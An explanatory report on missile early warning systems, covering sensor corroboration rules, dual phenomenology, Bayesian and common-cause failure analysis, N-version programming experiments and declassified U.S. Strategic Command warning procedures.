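# Encoding human skepticism in automated warning through corroboration rules

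## What missile warning systems do and what doubting them involves

An early warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect a missile attack and report it to a country's leaders. The United States and Russia have run such systems since the Cold War, and China now has its own warning satellites. Under a U.S. Space Force directive (2022), American warning units send their sensor data to missile warning centers and to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that guards North American airspace. Those centers pass an assessment to the American president and the Canadian prime minister. Crews have kept watch continuously inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, since 1966, according to *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony* (Shafran, 2026).

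These systems have sometimes reported attacks that were not happening. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study requested by Congress, reports that American officers recognised every such warning as false before a president had to decide anything. On paper, their reasons look fairly simple: a second sensor showed nothing, the attack made no strategic sense, or the data looked wrong. If they are that simple, a programmer could write them into the software as rules. Whether that would work is disputed, and understanding the dispute requires knowing how a warning comes about and how little time it leaves for a decision.

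### How a launch shows up

A ballistic missile burns its engines for only the first few minutes of flight and coasts the rest of the way. While the engines burn, the exhaust gives off strong infrared light, which satellites can detect from high orbit. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how the American Defense Support Program satellites, which newer infrared satellites have been replacing since 2011, did this. A line of about 6,000 detectors swept across the image of the Earth once every ten seconds. Processors on board then subtracted most of the slowly changing natural background and sent only about half a percent of the collected data to the ground, so a machine discarded nearly all the data before any person looked at it.

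After filtering, the system checks whether each remaining infrared signature looks like a missile's by comparing it with signatures from earlier missile launches. Hart and Goldwater (1980), two senators who investigated a pair of false alarms from June 1980, describe this comparison in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

Radar bounces radio waves off the missile itself, so it works whether or not the engines are burning. Its evidence comes later than infrared evidence because the missile first has to rise above the radar's horizon. The American warning system combines data from the ground and from space to assess whether an attack is under way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress. The Pentagon requires that two sensors using different physical effects, usually infrared and radar,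 both show an attack. It calls this requirement dual phenomenology, and the Congressional Research Service gives the official wording as "two independent information sources using different physical principles".

### The minutes left for a decision

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes from launch to impact. A submarine-launched missile can take much less because the submarine can fire from closer to its target. Forden and colleagues calculated in 2000 that American Trident missiles fired from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after Russian radars first detected them. Russia would have had no warning of missiles fired from the Pacific, where it then had neither radar nor satellite coverage.

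For the slower case, a Russian ICBM attack on the United States, Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, drew up a minute-by-minute account:

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the exhaust plume |
| 4 | Crews at NORAD and at Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, must report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
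| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and crews confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–22 | The president gives an order, which travels to the launch crews |
| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
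| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

Blair's table leaves the president about seven minutes. Other estimates are close to this, even though one might suspect Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades criticising this posture, of understating the time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces reports analysts' estimates of less than ten minutes, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that works on nuclear risk, gives "at most twelve".

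Crews first state their confidence in a warning at minute four, based on infrared evidence alone, because the radars cannot detect the missiles until minute ten at the earliest. If the radars do not detect them until minute fifteen, a president who insists on radar confirmation has about two minutes left.

The deadline matters only to a country that wants to be able to launch on warning, which means retaliating on sensor evidence before any warhead has exploded. American planners want this option mainly for ICBMs, which sit in fixed silos and cannot escape an attack. Officials also use the term "launch under attack", which the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the same way as launch on warning during the Cold War, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records. The Reagan administration's policy was to avoid relying irrevocably on launch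 on warning while leaving Soviet planners unsure what the United States would do.

People disagree about how much pressure this creates. Chambers and colleagues point out that a president can always wait. They think the pressure would be high only under a massive strike on American nuclear forces, which they call extremely unlikely. Paul Nitze, a veteran US official quoted by the National Security Archive, thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. The Archive reads Vladimir Putin's public remarks of 2018 as strong evidence that Russia has a posture similar to the American one, and Gebara (2026), in testimony to the US House of Representatives, described China as shifting toward one. A leader who has ruled out launch on warning can doubt a warning with little risk, because he or she will wait to see whether warheads arrive. Other leaders have to decide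 quickly whether to doubt it, which is one of the attractions of automating that doubt.

### Three steps and two errors

Strategic Command divides missile warning into three steps, according to a 2011 instruction summarised in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026). Detection means picking out an event, such as a launch, from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means using the event's location and direction to work out whether it threatens anyone of concern to the United States. Notification means sending the result to the command centers.

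A warning can go wrong at any of these steps, and each kind of failure needs a different fix. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. The sensors correctly detected the launches, but one launch produced an unusual projection of the area under threat. The problem was one of discrimination, because officers had to work out that nobody was attacking. The alarm of 3 June 1980 arose in notification. Hart and Goldwater traced it to a faulty integrated circuit in the equipment that put NORAD's results into message form. The circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros in the missile counts with the digit 2. The sensors were reporting no missiles, so a better infrared detector would not have prevented the alarm.

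Warning systems make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning of an attack that is not happening. A missed detection is a real event that the system fails to report or reports as harmless. Strategic Command's rules for regional warning units are somewhat harsher on failures to report. A unit that issues a false report must cancel it at once, whereas an operator who fails to release a valid one has committed a "mission failure". Misses can also happen without human error. Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

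Reducing either false alarms or missed launches tends to increase the other. If engineers raise the threshold for what counts as a launch, false alarms fall, but the system may miss a weak or unusual launch. Strategic Command concedes that crews can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never bring it to zero. Forden and colleagues believe that Russian satellites watched American missile fields through a filter for one of two narrow infrared bands in which the Earth looks dark, so that sunlight reflected off clouds would cause fewer false alarms. But the lower atmosphere absorbs light in those bands, so it also hides a missile early in its flight. In the 2.7-micrometre band a plume appears only once the missile has climbed to 10–15 km, and in the 4.3-micrometre band only at 30–40 km. The designers gave up roughly the first minute of warning to reduce false alarms.

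American designers kept their system sensitive and left people to sort threats from harmless detections. Hart and Goldwater found that in 1979 officers held 1,544 routine conferences on events that turned out to be neither threatening nor ambiguous launches, and 78 more on detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 the figures were 2,159 and 69. Almost all of these ended at the lowest level. Officers convened the next level up, the threat assessment conference, four times in 1979 and 1980. They had never convened the highest, the missile attack conference, which brings in the president.

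Given those numbers, the nuclear false alarms look like extreme cases of a daily routine rather than freak events. The right balance between speed and certainty depends on what the warning is for. Commanders in a war zone face short-range missiles with very short flight times, and a false alarm means some minutes in a shelter, so Strategic Command's policy for regional warning is to report fast and accept more false reports. For strategic warning, where the response could be a nuclear strike, it demands "unambiguous" information. Hayes calls that demand "often misleading if not delusional", because real information usually arrives degraded.

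Chambers and colleagues describe the same two errors among decision makers. A president might order a strike on a false or misunderstood warning, or fail to act in time on a true one because the evidence seemed too weak. Any rule that makes a warning system more sceptical makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely. The size of that increase can be calculated using probability theory, given how independent the sensors are.

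### Three ways of doubting a warning

A corroboration rule is any written or programmed rule that withholds a warning, or confidence in it, until independent evidence supports it. The best-known example is dual phenomenology, which means waiting for a second kind of sensor to confirm the warning. In November 1979, when a training tape fed a simulated Soviet first strike into NORAD's computers, American leaders checked the raw data from the warning satellites and found no launches.

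Another form of doubt is a plausibility check, which tests whether a reading makes sense given physics, strategy or earlier readings. In January 1995, Russian radars mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a Trident missile. The launch looked like an opening shot to blind the radars, but with no main attack behind it, which Forden and colleagues think would have puzzled "even the coldest Cold Warrior". Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who distrusted a satellite alarm in 1983, is the most famous doubter of this kind.

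People have also refused to act on data simply because they looked strange. Engineers use the term "anomaly rejection" for discarding or discounting data that differ from the system's expected data. On 3 June 1980, for example, the missile counts on American screens kept changing without a pattern, and different command posts saw different attacks.

Real events don't fit these categories neatly. On that June night, according to the Air Force personnel whom Hart and Goldwater's investigators interviewed, the command posts reached their verdict within minutes on three grounds: the sensors showed no missiles, the display did not follow the sequence expected from a launch, and the command posts' screens disagreed. That is close to one reason of each kind, but the officers who noticed that the sensors showed nothing were comparing a processed message with the feed it was supposed to summarise,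 not really consulting a second physical effect. In the 1995 case, Forden and colleagues infer that the supposed attack looked senseless partly because Russia's satellites showed no American ICBMs in flight, so a second sensor and a strategic judgment supported each other. (Russia has never released the official details.) A programmer who wanted to copy these doubts would have to decide which of several entangled reasons had led people to doubt the warning.

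### Whether the doubt can be written down

One side of the dispute holds that the reasons people gave were few and can be programmed. This view has considerable merit. Each of the reasons above fits in a sentence, and the satellites have long discarded background automatically without anyone calling that a loss of human judgment. After the June 1980 alerts, NORAD turned doubt into procedure. It added programs that check whether each outgoing message matches the data that went in. It also stopped using blank attack reports as its constant test messages, so a bad circuit could no longer change a zero into a count of incoming missiles. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had been under orders to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack. Under the new procedure, he was to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feed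 first in most conditions. The General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, reviewed the changes and concluded in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* that they should prevent a repeat of the June alerts.

The opposing view is that people picked the relevant reason out of an open-ended situation, and nobody has written down how they did it. On this view, a list of reasons compiled afterwards records only what mattered last time. NORAD's message checks deal with corrupted messages, so they would have been useless for judging a warning caused by a real Norwegian rocket. Even the new order to the duty officer held only "under most conditions", which leaves someone to decide when conditions are unusual. Chambers and colleagues say that analysts judging whether a warning is accurate consider the international situation, among other things, and it is hard to say in advance which facts about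 that situation will matter.

Hart and Goldwater worried about this too, even though they thought the human part of the system had worked. They asked whether anyone could write checklists for every possible scenario, and whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first. A rule that discards strange data would discard that attack's early signs along with the noise, and the officers, who had already concluded that their screens were wrong, might have done the same.

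The value of corroboration rules depends largely on whether they can cover every good reason to doubt a warning. If the next false alarm shows the same signs as earlier ones, rules can catch it in seconds, which matters when a president has seven to twelve minutes to decide. If the signs are new, the rules will pass it along, perhaps with added confidence because it passed every check. The historical record alone can't settle whether the rules would be enough, because there are only a handful of serious cases and all of them ended well, which makes it hard to tell good judgment from luck.

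The report must also draw on other kinds of evidence. It begins with probability theory, which shows the benefits and drawbacks of requiring sensors to agree. It then covers the corroboration rules that states have written down and the records of what exposed each nuclear false alarm. Petrov's kind of reasoning, judging a warning by the size of the attack it shows, needs separate treatment because it depends on guesses about an enemy's plans. The report next examines cases in which a check rejected something real. Aircraft, industrial plants, hospitals and earthquake networks have all automated some version of this doubt, and their accident reports and alarm statistics are far more plentiful than nuclear ones. The report then turns to experiments on whether automated checks make operators less inclined to doubt for themselves, and to security research on spoofing, in which an attacker feeds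 false but genuine-looking signals to several sensors at once. It ends with tests of whether an AI system could do the doubting itself.

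## What probability theory says about sensors that agree

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a second sensor adds. The formula is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. Odds of 1 to 9, for example, equal a probability of 10%.

odds of an attack after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

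The likelihood ratio of a sensor reading is the probability of getting that reading during a real attack, divided by the probability of getting it when nobody has attacked. It depends on the sensor. The prior odds, which are the odds of an attack before the warning, depend on everything else people know, such as whether the two countries are in a crisis.

If two sensors err independently, a false alarm on one does not make a false alarm on the other more likely, and their likelihood ratios multiply. A second, equally good sensor therefore adds as much evidence as the first. This is the mathematical case for dual phenomenology, and it is strong if the sensors really are independent.

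### A worked example

In a hypothetical system, each of two sensors detects a real attack with probability 0.99 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.001 in each ten-minute window. One alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.001 = 990, and two independent alarms have a ratio of 990 × 990 = 980,100.

Suppose that in peacetime the chance that an attack is under way in a given window is 1 in 10 million, or roughly one attack every two centuries. A single alarm raises the chance to about 1 in 10,000. If two excellent sensors both show an attack, the chance is still only about 9%, because in 10 million windows one would expect one real attack and ten occasions on which both sensors gave a false alarm by coincidence.

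If the chance of an attack during a severe crisis is 1 in 10,000 per window, or a bit over 1% per day, the same two readings give odds of 98 to 1 that an attack is under way, a probability of about 99%.

A rule that reports "high confidence" whenever two sensors agree would be badly overconfident on a quiet day and about right in a crisis, when an attack is more likely. A programmer could make the prior odds of an attack an input to the rule, but somebody would still have to choose the number by judging the international situation, since there is no record of past nuclear attacks on which to base it.

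American practice seems to have handled this crudely. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in the *Appendix and Supplement* to a paper on inadvertent nuclear war, quote Blair as writing that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two of the three justified high confidence. In the worked example, equal weighting is reasonable, because going from peace to crisis multiplies the odds of attack by 1,000, almost exactly as much as one sensor alarm does. But a crisis plus one alarm still gives only a 9% probability of attack, which supports Blair's worry that tension and a single false alarm could together convince NORAD that an attack had begun.

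### One cause behind both alarms

The example so far relies on independence. A common-cause failure is one fault or condition that makes several supposedly independent channels wrong together. Suppose that 2% of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that sets off both sensors. The chance of a joint false alarm is then

0.02 × 0.001 + (0.98 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000021

If the two sensors were independent, the probability that both give a false alarm would be 0.000001. A shared cause behind one in fifty of each sensor's false alarms makes joint false alarms about 21 times as common, which lowers the likelihood ratio of two agreeing sensors from 980,100 to about 47,000.

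| Chance of attack before any alarm | One sensor alarms | Both alarm, independent | Both alarm, 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (peace) | 0.01% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 (crisis) | 9% | 99% | 82% |

Even with an 82% chance of attack, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that a president who launched would be starting the war.

Adding sensors does not solve this. A third independent sensor would raise the peacetime figure from 9% to 99%, but if the common cause also sets off the third sensor, the figure stays at about 0.5%, because that cause produces almost all the remaining joint false alarms. Engineers who want a more trustworthy warning would probably do better to look for shared causes than to build another sensor of the same quality.

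RAND, the American policy research organisation, notes that requiring both satellite and radar evidence screens out false alarms that arise in only one of them, but not all false alarms. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) adds that messages that are not entirely independent can share systematic errors, from sources including biases, unrecognised assumptions and cultural perspectives. By that reasoning, two crews can make the same error because they expect the same thing. Matching errors can also come from a fault in a computer that handles both sensors' data, as in June 1980, or from an enemy who sets out to deceive both sensors at once.

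### Alarms that overlap by chance

False alarms also last for a while, because crews need time to explain them. Two unrelated ones can therefore be open at the same moment and look like corroboration. If sensor A gives λA false alarms a year, each lasting τA, and sensor B gives λB, each lasting τB, the expected number of overlaps per year is

λA × λB × (τA + τB)

An overlap starts when one sensor goes into alarm while the other is already in alarm. B is in alarm for a fraction λB × τB of the year, so A's alarms begin during B's at a rate of λA × λB × τB. Similarly, B's alarms begin during A's at a rate of λA × λB × τA, which is the other half of the formula.

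If each sensor has 50 false alarms a year, each lasting ten minutes, it is in false alarm about 0.1% of the time, as in the worked example. The formula gives 50 × 50 × 20 minutes, divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about one chance overlap every ten years. The common cause behind 2% of false alarms produces one joint false alarm every year. The two rates would be equal only if the common cause produced about 0.2% of false alarms.

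Chance overlaps and common-cause alarms also respond differently to improvements. If engineers halve each sensor's false alarm rate, chance overlaps fall to a quarter but common-cause alarms only to a half. If crews resolve alarms twice as fast, chance overlaps halve but common-cause alarms remain as frequent as before.

There is little real data on the American system. Barrett and colleagues report that NORAD held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983. This is the first meeting officers call when one sensor system shows a possible attack. They use an average time to resolve a conference of 1 to 6 minutes, with 3.5 as the most likely value. If two independent sensor systems had each caused half of the conferences, the formula would give one chance overlap about every 160 years at the lowest rate and one every five years at the highest. The range is so wide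 because the expected number of overlaps rises with the square of the conference rate.

In the 1980s the mathematician Linn Sennott examined the problem in a chapter called *Overlapping False Alarms*, from which Barrett and colleagues took some of their resolution times. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott made the best-known calculation in *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986). They used NORAD's false alarm data, assumed that the superpowers would launch on warning, and concluded that a long crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm serious enough to set off a nuclear strike.

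That figure is the chance of a sufficiently bad alarm, not the chance that a leader would launch because of it. It also applies only once a crisis has begun. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) point out in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* that Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how likely a crisis was.

The 50% estimate also depends heavily on how long leaders have to decide, because a false alarm is most dangerous when crews cannot explain it before time runs out. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy officer's thesis that followed six false alarms at NORAD between 1978 and 1980, also modelled the warning system, and Barrett and colleagues adapted their treatment of decision times and alarm durations from Marsh and Wallace. For a rough calculation, suppose resolution times follow an exponential distribution (the usual assumption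 for waiting times) with an average of 3.5 minutes, and the crisis lasts 30 days, as the American high alert over Cuba did in 1962. If leaders have 20 minutes, the chance that at least one alarm outlasts the deadline is between 1% and 6%, depending on which of NORAD's yearly rates one uses. If they have about three minutes, it is at least 75%. The estimate lies between these, so it is believable for attacks with short flight times but looks far too high if the only threat is an ICBM attack with a flight time of half an hour. Wallace and colleagues urged the superpowers to dismantle systems with short flight times.

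### Weighing sensors instead of counting them

Requiring two sensors to agree is only one way to combine them. *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (1986), by Z. Chair and P. K. Varshney, derives a rule for a center that receives only a yes or a no from each sensor. The rule minimizes errors on average if the sensors err independently. The center gives each answer a weight, adds the weights to a starting score for the prior odds, and declares a detection if the total is above zero. The weights are logarithms of likelihood ratios, so this is Bayes' rule with addition in place of multiplication.

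With base-10 logarithms, the worked example becomes easy to do by hand:

- A "yes" from either sensor adds 3 points, because its likelihood ratio is about 1,000.
- A "no" subtracts 2 points, because a working sensor is about 100 times likelier to show nothing in peace than during an attack.
- The starting score is −7 in peacetime and −4 in the crisis.

If both sensors report an attack in peacetime, the score is −7 + 3 + 3 = −1, so the center should not declare an attack. In the crisis the score is +2, so it should. If only one sensor reports an attack in the crisis, the score is −3, so it should not. Requiring both sensors to agree is the optimal rule when the prior odds of an attack are between about 1 in a million and 1 in 10. Below that range the center should not declare an attack even if both sensors report one, and above it one report is enough. Peacetime odds are below the range, so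 the rule fails under the conditions that hold nearly all the time.

This calculation unrealistically treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad. Planners can correct this by moving the threshold. If they think a miss is 100 times worse, the threshold drops to −2, and two yeses in peacetime are enough for a declaration. The threshold should also depend on what the declaration leads to. A 9% chance of attack is high enough to justify waking a general but far too low to justify launching missiles, so a sensible system would have several thresholds.

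The optimal rule is most useful when the sensors differ in quality. Suppose a radar detects only 60% of attacks because some missiles fly outside its coverage, while its false alarm rate stays the same as before. A "no" from it subtracts only 0.4 points, since it would often show nothing even during an attack. A rule that both sensors must agree would let this weak evidence block a warning from the excellent satellite.

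However, the optimal rule needs more information than the "both must agree" rule. Engineers must know each sensor's error rates, including how often it would miss a kind of attack nobody has ever launched, and someone must keep the prior odds up to date. If the sensors share a common cause, adding their scores exaggerates the evidence. With the 2% common cause, two yeses are worth about 4.7 points instead of 6. The "both must agree" rule can operate without any of these numbers, and a commander can understand it at once, which may be why it has lasted.

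A country worried about delay has more reason to prefer fusion. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China's posture probably lacks dual phenomenology and that Beijing probably wants to reduce false alarms through technology instead of political or regulatory safeguards that could slow its reaction.

### What agreement costs

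Requiring sensors to agree means missing more attacks. In the worked example, one sensor misses 1% of attacks, and two that must agree miss about 2%. That looks like a small increase in exchange for cutting joint false alarms to one in a million. Plants that use voting logic can add a third sensor and act when any two agree, which in this example would cut misses to 0.03%.

The 2% figure holds only if the sensors miss attacks at random, but an enemy chooses how to attack. When both sensors must agree, an attacker who can evade either one evades the whole system, so the real miss rate depends on the weaker sensor's worst case.

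The cost in time may matter more. Barrett and colleagues model two rules: one under which a single family of sensors, either satellite or radar, is enough for a decision, and one that requires both. (They call these "launch on warning" and "launch under attack", although officials have often used the two terms interchangeably.) Their figures for how long leaders would have, most of which come from Wallace and colleagues, are these best guesses:

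| Attack | One family of sensors | Both families |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs aimed at the United States | about 20 minutes | about 15 minutes |
| ICBMs aimed at Russia | 16 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Submarine missiles aimed at the United States | about 3 minutes | about 0 |
| Submarine missiles aimed at Russia | about 0 | about 0 |

For ICBMs, waiting for the second sensor takes about five minutes, which seems worthwhile. For submarine missiles fired at the United States, it takes all of the decision time, so a president who insisted on agreement would in effect be choosing to ride out the attack. That may well be the right choice, but it would be better to make it in advance than to discover it during a warning.

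Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries require two families of sensors in calm periods but only one in a crisis. Bayes' rule partly supports this, since higher prior odds mean less evidence is needed. But in the worked example, the prior odds have to rise a thousandfold to make up for the missing sensor, and that only brings the probability back to the peacetime 9%.

Blair described a further relaxation, which Barrett and colleagues also quote. In a crisis, NORAD would count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a positive sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. Even if an attacker were certain to disable the sensor, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1 divided by the chance of an ordinary outage. For a sensor that is out of service 1% of the time, the limit is 100, which would raise a 1 in 10,000 probability of attack during a crisis to only about 1%.

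### Testing independence on separately written programs

Nobody can stage a million nuclear warnings and count how often two sensors err together. Software engineers could run a comparable test in the 1980s, because some of them were also relying on the assumption that errors are independent. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the combination should be far more reliable than any single version.

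Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They used a program whose task is close to missile warning. It read simulated radar echoes, decided whether they came from a threatening object, and if so signalled the launch of an interceptor. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and recorded a failure whenever any of a version's 241 results for a case differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

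Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

A shared classroom does not explain the result, since one Virginia program failed 323 times and a particular Irvine program failed on every one of those tests. If the failures had been independent, less than one such coincidence would have been expected. The shared mistakes were ones that sensible people make. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but false on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot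 that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the experiment, arguing that Knight and Leveson had measured only their own casual process. They cited the student programmers, too few acceptance tests, a six-page specification and no strict rules for communication. A later UCLA experiment, with paid two-person teams and a 64-page specification, had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

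In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted faults, but a voting system depends on whether programs fail on the same input, which different faults can cause. They argued that the long UCLA specification told the programmers how to solve the problem, which left less room for the versions to differ. They also cited a NASA project in which four universities wrote 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's. A group led by David Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, analysed those programs in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* and, according to Knight and Leveson, reached the same conclusion they had.

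The reply seems convincing on the narrow question of whether anyone may assume independence. It is much less informative about how large the dependence will be elsewhere, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied. Both sides tested small programs written by students.

Redundancy still helped. The average version failed on 0.07% of the tests, while groups of three that voted failed on 0.004%, about 18 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed several hundred times less often. Corroboration between warning sensors probably works in the same way, with a real benefit that is much smaller than multiplying their individual failure rates would suggest. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) notes that the question has come up again in software because language models have made extra versions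 cheap to produce.

### Why separate channels fail together

Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain how programs written separately can still fail together. Some situations are harder than others. If one channel has just failed, the situation is probably a hard one, and the other channel is then likelier to fail than it normally would be. They start with two channels that each fail once in a thousand demands, and warn that engineers may not claim one failure in a million for the pair. The correct formula is

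chance that both fail = pA × pB + covariance

where pA and pB are the channels' separate failure rates and the covariance measures how far the two find the same situations hard. To see how large the extra term can be, suppose 1% of situations are hard, each channel fails on a tenth of those, and neither ever fails on the rest. Each channel fails once in a thousand times overall, but they fail together once in ten thousand times, which is a hundred times more often than multiplication predicts.

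Littlewood and Rushby studied safety systems in which either of two channels can shut down a reactor, so the system fails only if both channels fail. The same formula applies to a warning rule that requires two sensors to agree, because the rule gives a false alarm only if both sensors do.

Dual phenomenology keeps the covariance low when a source of false warnings affects only one type of sensor. Sunlight reflected off clouds can cause a false warning from an infrared satellite but doesn't affect radar. A research rocket on a suspicious course can cause false warnings from both, because it has a real plume and returns a real echo. Both sensors would be right that there was a rocket, but their agreement would not show why someone had launched it.

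Littlewood and Rushby found one case in which multiplying probabilities is safe. At the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, a protection channel with about 100,000 lines of code works alongside a much simpler hard-wired one. Engineers might reasonably believe that the simple channel has no design faults, but nobody could believe that of the complex one. Let pA be the chance that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and pB the chance that the simple channel has any fault at all. Whether the simple channel has a fault does not change from one demand to the next, so a failure of the complex channel gives no information about it. If both numbers are known, the chance that both channels fail on a given demand is at most pA × pB.

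Sensors cannot benefit from this, since every sensor sometimes errs. Simple checking programs might benefit, including NORAD's comparison of outgoing messages with the input data. A corroboration rule is short enough that engineers could plausibly prove its code correct.

The proof would show only that the program does what its specification requires. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for mistakes that affect both channels, such as misunderstanding what the system is supposed to do, and the bound becomes roughly C + pA × pB. They note that wrong requirements seem to be the main source of failure in many safety-critical systems. British guidance for civil nuclear plants recommends that assessors never claim a common-cause probability below 1 in 100,000, however good the evidence. If two channels each have a figure of 1 in 1,000, C at that minimum is ten times the product. In the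 worked example, the 2% common cause gives 2 in 100,000, only twice the British minimum. The guidance covers reactors rather than missile sensors, but it suggests that 2% was not an especially pessimistic assumption.

Testing cannot easily show whether a particular system's sensors fail independently, either. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high. For warning sensors, part of the difficulty is the time required. A common cause behind 2% of false alarms would show up within a few years, because it would produce about one joint false alarm a year. But to be 95% confident that joint false alarms occur in no more than one ten-minute window in a million,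 crews would need to observe about three million windows without one. That would take 57 years, during which nobody could change the sensors or the software.

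## The corroboration rules that states have written down

The most detailed warning rules any military has released are probably those in Strategic Command's SI 534-16, a 2011 instruction that divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 through a Freedom of Information Act request. Its director, Hayes, warns that newer rules may have replaced the instruction. At least one of the 2011 requirements has lasted, since the U.S. Space Force directive of December 2022 still calls for "unambiguous" missile warning.

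### Dual phenomenology as a measure of coverage

In the passages of the instruction that Hayes quotes, dual phenomenology is a measure of coverage, not an order to withhold attack reports until radar confirms them. "Warning coverage" means the system's ability to detect missile launches with both infrared satellites and radars. Strategic Command rates satellite and radar coverage separately, by how much of a defined threat area each covers: green for 75% or more, yellow for 25% to 74.9%, and red for less.

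These bands are wide. If the satellites and the radars each cover 75% of the area, both ratings are green, but they could miss entirely different quarters, leaving only half the area covered by both. Two yellow ratings of 50% could mean no overlap. The real overlap is probably much larger, because satellites in high orbit see very large areas, but a commander could not tell that from the colours.

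The ratings show commanders in advance where a second kind of sensor could confirm an attack, but crews can still report an attack before that confirmation. In Blair's timeline, officers can notify the president before any radar has detected the missiles. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, the president would then decide whether to launch even if nobody had established that the warning was real. Dual phenomenology therefore seems to affect how officers assess an attack once it is under discussion, but not whether they raise the alarm.

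No public rule appears to require a president to wait for both sensors either. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* disputes a claim that American doctrine permits launch once "multiple, independent sensors" detect an attack. It cites a fact sheet in which the State Department denies that the United States has a launch-on-warning doctrine. This denial leaves open what evidence a president would need to launch anyway.

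### Checks that a machine can easily make

Other parts of the instruction are much easier to turn into software. Strategic Command sends sensor data over a fast peacetime link and also over a slower link built to survive an attack, so that at least one copy is likely to arrive. Usually both do, and software at the receiving center deletes the second copy so that one detection isn't mistaken for two. Regional warning units have a similar rule for operators. If a unit reports one missile under two track numbers, it must cancel one of the messages at once.

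Regional units also have to report within minutes when a sensor, processor or communications link fails. Strategic Command rates their infrared coverage of an area green only if two satellites can see all of it from different angles. Two views help locate a missile and expose errors in a single satellite, such as a glint visible from only one direction. But both satellites detect infrared light, so this is not dual phenomenology.

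A less mechanical check is to compare detections with planned launches. Strategic Command sorts domestic and cooperative launches into three types, according to whether sensors will probably detect them and whether they could become reportable events. Research rockets are in the third type, which sensors probably will not detect but might. Comparing a detection with a list of these launches would be easy to program, but the check fails if the notice of a launch never reaches the people watching, as apparently happened with the Norwegian rocket in 1995.

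The instruction also requires officers to assess every nuclear detonation, even if they have already concluded that earlier missiles or detonations were an attack. On paper, this prevents an early mistake from automatically deciding every later assessment.

### Two presses of a button, and when to skip one

In peacetime, an operator at a regional warning unit must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may allow a single action. U.S. Strategic Command's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004) states the rule in nearly the same words, so it lasted at least seven years.

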